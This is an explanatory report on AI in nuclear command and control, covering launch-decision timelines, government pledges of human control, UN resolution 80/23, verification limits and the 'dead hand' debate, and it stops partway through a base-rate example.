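# Why keeping a human in the loop is not enough to make AI in nuclear decision-making safe, and what could replace it

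## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states runs its own version. Several are considering artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it, and governments have responded to the resulting worry by promising that a human will always make the decision to launch. The value of that promise depends on what information reaches that person and how many minutes remain to check it.

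The American system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes the system's five functions from the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, connecting the president with advisers, passing on the president's orders, and managing the forces. The people who run the system follow an "always/never" rule, which means the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Speed helps meet the first requirement, but a missile attack leaves little time to also make the checks that help meet the second.

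The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, according to retired Air Force lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A far larger number of intelligence platforms, conventional sensors and data networks lie outside NC3 but can still feed information into it. These outside systems matter because AI is arriving in them first.

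### One warning, minute by minute

The hardest case for the system is launch under attack, which means firing back after warning of an incoming strike but before the warheads land. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, describes it as the option to fire American land-based missiles during the roughly thirty minutes that Russian missiles are in flight. The pressure to launch quickly arises because silos are fixed and make good targets, while missiles on submarines at sea can be launched later.

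Terminology varies. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, calls the same thing "launch on warning", while Hays keeps "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. Experts also disagree on whether the option is wise. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the science adviser Richard Garwin thought it strengthened deterrence, that the future Reagan official Fred Iklé decried it in the Washington Post, and that the Minuteman missiles stayed on hair-trigger alert after the Cold War ended. A president does not have to use it. American plans also allow for riding out an attack and responding later, Hays notes, and the government deliberately leaves open which it would choose.

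The times below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). They are an expert reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, not an official timetable.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning crews must report their confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way: none, medium or high |
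| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option to the Pentagon war room and proves identity with a code |
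| 18–20 | The war room transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the weapons |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

In the first minute, a warning satellite registers heat, which can come from sources other than missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which newer procedures may have replaced. Peter Hayes, who is not the same person as Peter Hays, directs the Nautilus Institute, which obtained the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection distinguishes a launch from noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination determines whether the missile's heading and location make it a threat to the United States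 or its interests. Notification passes the result to the command centres. Operators can balance how well the system performs each task against how many false reports it produces, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

The balance between speed and accuracy depends on what the warning is for. Commanders of troops within range of shorter-range missiles want the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports to get it, while strategic warning has to be close to error-free. The same infrared satellites supply both kinds of warning. This tradeoff also affects how operators release missile reports. In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release one, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to a single action.

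The main protection against a false strategic warning is a requirement for two kinds of sensor, infrared in space and radar on the ground. They rely on different physics, so one odd reflection cannot trigger both. This protection weakens when time is short. In Blair's timeline, the president is already hearing response options by minute ten, while the radar data arrive between minutes ten and fifteen, so even confirmation that comes on schedule comes during the deliberation it should precede.

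Assessment takes place in a series of conferences over secure lines. Hays describes early sessions in which officers assess the warning data, a missile attack conference that also considers responses, and a final one to oversee the transmission of orders. Each follows a script. According to Blair, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretaries of defence and state and other senior figures are supposed to join the call but sometimes fail to do so in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

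Blair estimates that this leaves the president about seven minutes, while Lewis allows two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because Blair's includes further updates from the briefers, but neither leaves time for an independent check of the evidence. Other attacks would leave less time. Hays puts total warning at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental strike and at only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet, and it is final. The president cannot countermand it if the alarm turns out to be false, and nobody can disable a land-based missile in flight.

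### Kinds of unintended use, and where the person stands

People use the phrase "accidental nuclear war" for different kinds of events. In a true accident, a weapon detonates or launches through a malfunction or mishap, without anyone deciding to use it. In mistaken use, a leader with full authority orders a launch because a warning was false or somebody misjudged the adversary. In unauthorised use, someone without the authority launches a weapon.

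The safeguards differ accordingly. Against accidents, the United States has given up liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles and largely moved away from warheads with sensitive explosives, as Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council, explained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Against unauthorised use, Hays lists the two-person rule, which requires two operators to confirm and act independently; split knowledge, under which no single person has all the information needed to arm a weapon; and permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to authorised codes. None of these safeguards stops a mistaken launch, because the order is genuine and the codes are valid. Protection against mistakes has to come earlier in the chain, from the sensors and the people who interpret them, which is also where most proposed uses of AI lie.

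In this setting, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the system can take it. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. When the person is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. The terms apply to one action at a time, so a president can be in the loop for the launch order while, several steps earlier, a program discards radar returns without anyone reviewing its choices. Some governments and experts therefore speak of meaningful human control, a stricter standard that still lacks an agreed definition. It requires that the person have the information, time and authority to judge and to refuse. Time is the hardest of these to provide, on either estimate of how many minutes the president would have.

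### From written rules to learned patterns

Nuclear warning has relied on automation almost from the start. Hays traces it to SAGE, an American air defence network begun in the early 1950s, whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites identified missile plumes by their infrared signature. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, also lists Cold War automation programs for missile targeting, missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders.

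These older programs were rule-based. A programmer wrote down what the machine should do in each situation. For example, a rule might tell it to report a possible launch if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. Such a program works well on inputs its programmers foresaw and becomes unreliable on others. When it fails, an engineer can at least look for the wrong or missing rule.

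In machine learning, developers give a program many examples instead of writing its rules. The examples might be sensor tracks labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Deep learning does this through many layers of artificial neurons, and the largest language models contain up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Machine learning handles far messier data than hand-written rules can, but it also fails in different ways. Saltini stresses that people struggle to reconstruct how a large model got from input to output, and that such a model can be confidently wrong, as when a vision system detects an object that is not there. She wants to distinguish firmly between rule-based programs, simple machine learning and deep learning because their risks differ so much. A small classifier that sorts tracks by a few measurements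 is much easier to test than a language model that summarises intelligence.

For NC3, this causes problems in testing. The military certifies its nuclear warning satellites through a formal process meant to show that they perform exactly as intended and add no error or ambiguity to the chain. Certification suits a closed system that stays the same from year to year. Hays thinks it is already falling behind newer networks that mix military and commercial satellites, and a model that its developers keep retraining is even harder to certify.

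Rule-based systems could automate much of nuclear command without AI. The standard example is the Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which Vaddi cites in ChinaTalk to argue that machines in nuclear command are nothing new. Public knowledge of Perimeter comes largely from former Soviet officers and designers, who say it entered service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. The high command had to activate it in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions while the system checked its links to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version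 without the crew.

Perimeter was partly automated. Fixed rules determined when the crew received the power to launch, and the crew decided whether to use it. There was a human in the loop, but one who sat underground and had only a few sensor readings and a silent line to judge what was happening outside.

### What AI does now, function by function

General Anthony Cotton did much to bring AI into public discussion of US nuclear forces while he headed US Strategic Command. Saltini reports that in 2024 he acknowledged the command was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising NC3. He expected AI to automate data collection and processing and to speed up sharing with allies, and he insisted on keeping a human in the loop. He repeated the theme to the Senate in March 2025. Admiral Rich Correll succeeded him on 5 December 2025, according to Defense Daily's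 *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*, and the command is now inviting companies and universities into a research partnership on NC3.

Public evidence suggests that little AI has entered the nuclear system itself, though the extent varies by function. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June 2026 that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September 2025, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures, though he thought its spread into adjacent systems "all but certain".

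Maintenance is the least contentious use of AI and among the least documented. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI to scan sensor readings for odd patterns that point to a failing instrument, so that operators could recognise a warning caused by broken equipment. This would be useful because technical faults have caused several false alarms. Shanahan expects AI to help with the design, safety and security of warheads. Both describe possibilities, not systems in service.

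**Cybersecurity.** Scharre and Depp do report progress on cybersecurity within NC3 itself, but they give no details. According to Hays, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing software agents to defend critical military networks. Hays also sees a use for AI in rerouting communications around jamming faster than people could. The report of progress seems to conflict with Shanahan's "no evidence" statement nine months earlier. Either the Pentagon made progress in the meantime, or Shanahan meant only warning and decision-making, not network defence.

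**Sensor processing.** Semi-automated detection and tracking has been in use for decades, and the machine-learning version is in development. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was building software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In November 2026, Agahi was still describing what the software could do "if successful". The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In Blair's sequence, such tools would operate mostly before the president hears anything, while the crews are forming their confidence report. A good filter would spare the crews false alarms and might gain time. But learned filters face the same trade-off as older ones, and one set to discard more false tracks may discard a real one.

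**Data fusion.** Plans are most specific for combining data from many sensors into one picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited proposals for the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software that would merge live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. It should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone" and provide its reasoning, a confidence score and the origin of its data. Its alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", with one output for people and another for command-and-control machines. Vendors who can show automated retraining will have an advantage.

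The project description does not mention nuclear command, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the plan in the context of the missile and drone wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators have to ration interceptors. Proposals were due on 24 September, so the tool is only planned. It is still a good example of an adjacent system, because missile warning informs nuclear decisions, and a tool built for conventional missile defence could shape the picture that reaches the nuclear chain of command. The promised role for an analyst in the loop would also be only one of three settings. Hays similarly argues that the Pentagon's wider effort to network its sensors and weapons is a conventional programme, but that its threat-detection tools bear directly on strategic forces.

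**Intelligence analysis.** AI is in operational use in intelligence analysis, outside NC3. Project Maven began applying it to surveillance data in 2017, and Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Shanahan worries most that AI-generated analysis will reach nuclear decisions indirectly. An analyst might use a language model to draft an assessment that feeds into a broader one, which then reaches people weighing nuclear options who don't know a model was involved. He would require analysts to disclose any such use. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, drawing on contracting records and commanders' statements, argues that AI is also entering the systems used to predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disable to prevent it, which the military calls "left of launch" work. The article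 is alarmed in tone, and contracting records are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has in service. If the claim is right, AI could influence a crisis well before the first minute of Blair's clock.

**Proposing courses of action.** This use of AI is still only being discussed. Hays imagines software that models how an adversary would react to a given American move. Vaddi suggests that AI could recommend options to the president and keep track of which targets other strikes have already destroyed, which people could hardly do during a nuclear war. Hays says the United States has made no explicit policy decision to bring AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Most analysts oppose giving AI a role in launch authority, which is a narrower position than opposing its use anywhere in NC3. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control who spoke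 alongside Vaddi, called "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" reading of American policy. He thinks AI belongs throughout the system, including in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

### Russia, China and what outsiders cannot see

Much less is public about the other nuclear powers. China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equivalent statement, although Saltini finds a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement will remain central. Neither fact shows what software either country runs in its warning centres. Vaddi, who worked on these questions in government, calls how each country integrates AI into its military "a well-kept secret". Saltini expects states to use AI where they feel weakest, so American practice is a poor guide to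 what China or Russia does. Shanahan adds that some other nuclear states separate nuclear and conventional systems less clearly than the United States does. The best-known Russian case is Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear delivery system rather than a warning system. McGuire mentions American worries that it could lead to accidental use or escalation.

Even for the United States, the public record has large gaps. Most information on NC3 is classified, which in Saltini's words allows "only for an approximate understanding". The rules for certifying NC3 systems and the workings of modern permissive action links are secret. The 111-page warning instruction that Hayes analysed dates from 2011 and was released in 2018 with the ten measures of how well regional missile warning performs blacked out. Anyone outside government trying to judge whether AI would make nuclear warning more or less reliable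 therefore has to do so without knowing how reliable it is now.

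## What governments have promised about human control

Outsiders cannot see inside nuclear warning centres, so the best public evidence of what governments intend is what they have signed, said and voted on. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said that people will decide on nuclear use. Some of these commitments cover the sensors and analysts that inform a leader, while others cover only the leader's order.

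### Broad and narrow promises

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) contains the broadest pledge on human control by nuclear-armed states. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted this working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. The three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

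Read plainly, the word "informing" extends the pledge even to a program that discards radar tracks as noise, far from the launch order. It is much less clear what the pledge requires for such a program. An officer could approve each discarded track, an officer could watch a running total on a screen, or engineers could have set the filter's threshold months earlier. All three involve humans in some way, but only the first puts a human in the loop. A government could also decide that the filter is not "critical" and that the pledge therefore doesn't cover it. The paper contains no definitions and does not mention AI.

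In the same list, the three governments say they maintain procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This is hard to reconcile with launch under attack, which gives the American president only a few minutes to decide. The claim is more plausible if the president waits until after the attack to respond.

In February 2023 the State Department tried to turn the pledge into an international norm by putting almost identical words into a political declaration on military AI. The clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, required human involvement but did not exclude AI. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstated it as a provision to keep AI out of nuclear weapons employment altogether.

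By November, the declaration no longer included the nuclear clause. The United States announced that month that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, which the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) describes as not legally binding. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) summarizes the final version, listing oversight, testing and staff training but nothing about nuclear weapons. Saltini also finds the nuclear language only in the "original version". The United States had not abandoned the policy, since its diplomats were still repeating the 2022 wording in October 2025, but it had given up a chance to have dozens of other governments endorse it.

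The language reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, which came out of the 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Nearly 100 countries attended and nearly 60 endorsed the document, but China did not endorse it, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*.

Two months later, China accepted a narrower statement. President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. This was the two countries' first joint statement on AI and nuclear arms, and the United States had spent months pressing China to talk about nuclear weapons at all.

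The Lima wording omits "informing." Software could therefore produce the entire assessment of an attack, rank the responses and recommend one, and both countries would still have kept their promise as long as a person approved the decision. Even the Soviet Perimeter system would arguably comply, because the crew in the bunker decided whether to fire.

### American law

Congress has put a version of the promise into law. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, enacted in December 2024, makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It names the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. "Positive" means that a person has to act, so a system that fires unless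 someone objects in time would not meet the requirement.

The provision protects orders better than it protects the warning data that inform them. It covers message validation, which goes beyond the diplomatic texts, none of which mentions forged or corrupted orders. However, it does not expressly require a person to review warning data or the software that interprets them. A statement of policy also creates no penalty or testing standard by itself, and Congress can revise it in any later year's act.

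A stricter bill, proposed in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others, failed to become law. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". Unusually, the bill defined this phrase, to mean human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. It would have prevented a machine from launching a weapon on its own, but would have done little to stop a president who controlled all those things from acting on a false warning.

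### The General Assembly vote

Mexico took the matter to the United Nations in 2025, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the first co-sponsors. In the resulting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems as a whole, whether or not they contain AI. The 2022 pledge is narrower, covering only "critical" actions.

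The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry this out. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for its five recognised powers, so this request arguably leaves out India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, although the main demand does not. In the preamble, the Assembly worries about distorted information and shortened response times as well as machines that launch weapons by themselves.

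None of this is binding, despite the word "demands". In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft proposed no new mechanism or process. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

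Governments could vote against the resolution and still support human control. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated their 2022 pledge almost word for word. Their objection is partly accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and reducing nuclear risk, not for making warning systems more reliable. Mexico argued that governments should avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

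A wider hostility to UN rules on AI probably also motivated the United States. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and said it preferred to discuss the subject elsewhere. Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

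India explained its abstention more fully than any other country. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that governments still lacked a common understanding of the concepts involved. India also thought AI might improve nuclear command, and it did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.

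The other explanations come second-hand, from a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the issue before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the draft ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run their systems and disclose information about them. Mennesson and Harjani say only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. They give no reason for North Korea or Israel, and Israel's delegate did not discuss this resolution when explaining votes on 3 November.

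Some supporters also had doubts. Switzerland voted yes but said the draft neglected the specific features of human control in the nuclear field and left the follow-up work vague. It also questioned whether the preamble confused weaknesses specific to AI with those of digital systems generally, and whether it overstated the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt, by contrast, regretted how much ambition the sponsors had given up in search of agreement, only for the nuclear powers to "turn their back" anyway.

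Diplomacy since then has not closed the gap. The 2026 NPT review conference was an obvious place to agree on definitions, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. At a conference of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 member states called for nuclear arms to remain entirely under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to a Telugu-language report, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

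### Two accounts of one meeting

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways that do not quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

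The first version would cover even routine targeting and perhaps the handling of warning data. The second covers only major operations. A nuclear strike would certainly count as one, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and an assessment that missiles are on their way is not an operation. Having a human "involved" is also weaker than the "human control" in the Lima statement.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, although it says the two men "agreed" to draw up an action plan for China-U.S. relations. It does not mention military or nuclear uses of AI.

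VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement may well reflect a real understanding between the two presidents, but it is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments published in roughly the same form.

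### The texts side by side

| Text | Who has committed | What people must control | Is human control defined? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT working paper, 2022 | France, Britain, United States; political pledge | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | No | None |
| US declaration, February 2023 version | United States, as a proposal to others | Same as 2022 | No | None |
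| US declaration, November 2023 version | Endorsing states; political pledge | No nuclear clause | Not applicable | None |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Nearly 60 states, not China; political pledge | Similar to 2022 | No | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China; political pledge | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | US government; policy set in law | Execution of the president's decision | No | Congress only |
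| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nobody legally; no nuclear-armed state voted for it | The whole of NC3 | No | Voluntary reporting |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026, in Bessent's account | United States and China; oral | "Major" military operations; nuclear use not mentioned | No | None announced |

Fewer nuclear-armed states accept the broader promises. China has joined the United States in promising human control over the launch decision, but it has not accepted the wording that extends this control to informing the decision. Russia appears in the table only as one of the states that the Assembly addressed.

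In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find broad agreement on keeping human control, but no clear statement from governments of which actions it must cover. One country may understand it as a human in the loop, another as a human on the loop. Countries also define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, which is much narrower than the American one. Two governments could therefore promise human control over their whole NC3 and mean different sets of systems.

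Vague wording probably made the Lima statement possible, since negotiators who had insisted on a list of functions would likely have reached no agreement. The same wording also allows a government to add a great deal of AI to its warning system without having to decide whether it has broken a promise.

### Why software is so hard to verify

Even if governments agreed on definitions, they would have trouble checking each other, because traditional arms control relies on counting weapons. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia limited their deployed missiles, bombers and warheads. To check compliance, each side used satellites, exchanged data and could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Silos are visible from space, and a country that wants to cheat needs time and factories to build another missile.

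An inspector would find very little to count in software. A computer that recommends an action and waits for approval looks exactly like one that acts by itself. The difference may be a single setting, as in the Pentagon's planned tool for tracking space and missile threats. Operators could change that setting the day after an inspector watched an officer approve every alert.

A serious inspection would have to examine the code, the trained model, the data feeds and the links to other systems. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that, because an adversary could use the same information to blind the warning system or feed it false data. A country could therefore make itself less safe by proving that it had kept its promise.

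Even full access might not let inspectors verify a promise of human control. They could not work out a large model's behaviour by reading its parameters, and testing would show only how it behaves in the cases they thought to test. Human control also requires that an officer has the time to question an alert and the standing to overrule it. These depend on training, staffing and habit, and a government can stage a demonstration of all three.

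Cryptography could help a little. A state could hand over a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the program had not changed. They would still need access to the machine, and the check would not show them what the program does in a crisis or whether another program is running alongside it.

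Saltini concludes that there is "no simple way to verify" such declarations even if every nuclear power made one, and she worries that this will lead states to misread each other's intentions. Even an honest government that keeps people in charge of its warning system has no good way to prove it, so a cautious adversary may plan for the worst. Published policies of the kind the Assembly requested would give outsiders something to compare with budgets, contracts and exercises, but they would not solve the problem.

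### The case for an American dead hand

Some specialists think it is a mistake to promise human control. In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it. The American command system depends on the president living long enough to receive a warning, choose a response and transmit the order. If an enemy believes it can kill the president or cut communications first, the threat of retaliation deters it less.

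They considered other remedies, including a stronger ability to absorb an attack and strike back, and found them insufficient. They proposed an automated strategic response system based on AI. It would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces, following choices made in advance.

The case for setting launch rules in advance is stronger than the Dr Strangelove comparison suggests. A president who sets the rules in peacetime can take months and consult anyone, which is a better way to choose a policy than a seven-minute telephone call. Supporters could even say that a human had made the decision, only earlier. The Lima wording does not clearly exclude that reading, though resolution 80/23 and the American requirement of positive human action come much closer to doing so. In a survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, automated nuclear threats appeared more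 credible, which gives the deterrent logic some support.

A president cannot decide in advance whether a particular warning is true. The machine would have to make that judgement alone, with less data to learn from than for any other judgement. Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems on, and nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Perimeter waited for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are harder to mistake than a missile's hot plume seen from space. The designers of an American system meant to cope with shorter warning times would be under pressure to make it act sooner.

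Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The simplest objection is that the proposal automates the wrong part of the problem. American missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack on Washington, so retaliation depends on a lawful successor being alive and able to contact them, not on ordering it before the warheads arrive. Airborne command posts, tougher communications and clear rules of succession address that need directly and leave a person able to decide that the alarm was false.

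Lowther and McGiffin also had little support among the officials who would have had to build such a system. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was responsible for getting AI into as much of the American military as possible. He said that September that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

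## The argument that a human decision-maker does not limit the risk

Three weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima, two researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argued that promises like theirs do little to prevent an unintended launch. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, did not object to keeping people in charge. They objected that nobody knows how often a human approval step fails, so a government that promises one has not said how likely an accident is. Their argument has six premises:

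1. AI can alter the information that reaches the person who decides.
2. It can produce results faster than people can check them.
3. People cannot fully trace how it reached a result.
4. People may trust it too much or too little.
5. Its errors can enter nuclear decisions through adjacent systems, which lie outside NC3.
6. A promise of human control makes governments feel safer than they are.

Saltini and Pan conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the probability of an unintended launch stays below any particular level. This would be true even if human checks prevented nine in ten mistaken launches, because nobody has measured how many they prevent. The stronger claim, that the human adds almost no protection, depends on how far the first five premises hold in practice. They call the discussion of AI's effect on nuclear risk "largely speculative".

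### Information that has already passed through a model

The Lima promise would allow software to run the whole warning chain, as long as a person made the final decision. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the leader would then know only what the software had supplied about the attack.

Nothing public suggests that any government has built such a chain, and leaders have always depended on other people's summaries. Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But AI does make a difference when several offices use the same model. Ten analysts summarising a day's intelligence will make different mistakes, and a careful reader may notice where they disagree. If one model writes all ten summaries, they may all contain the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

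During the 2026 war with Iran, an AI error passed through ordinary intelligence channels and nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered details of the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

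People were in the loop throughout. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since CNN's account leaves open exactly how the analyst used the chatbot and what prompted the second look. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, gave Keating a simpler explanation: bad intelligence officers have always passed on conclusions without explaining how uncertain their sources were, and AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

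The incident also supports human control, because people did stop the operation. But they had time to reopen the report while the ship was still at sea. A president facing incoming warheads would have only a few minutes, and might not know that a chatbot had written part of the briefing.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

A person who receives a warning has to judge how likely it is to be true. This depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose one suspicious event in a million is a real attack, and a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other events.

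A billion suspicious events would then include 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 999 of them. It would also flag 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 events, or about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of alarms would be real attacks. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, there would still be about 100,000 false alarms, and about 1% of alarms would be real.

The general rule is:

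odds of attack after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is not)

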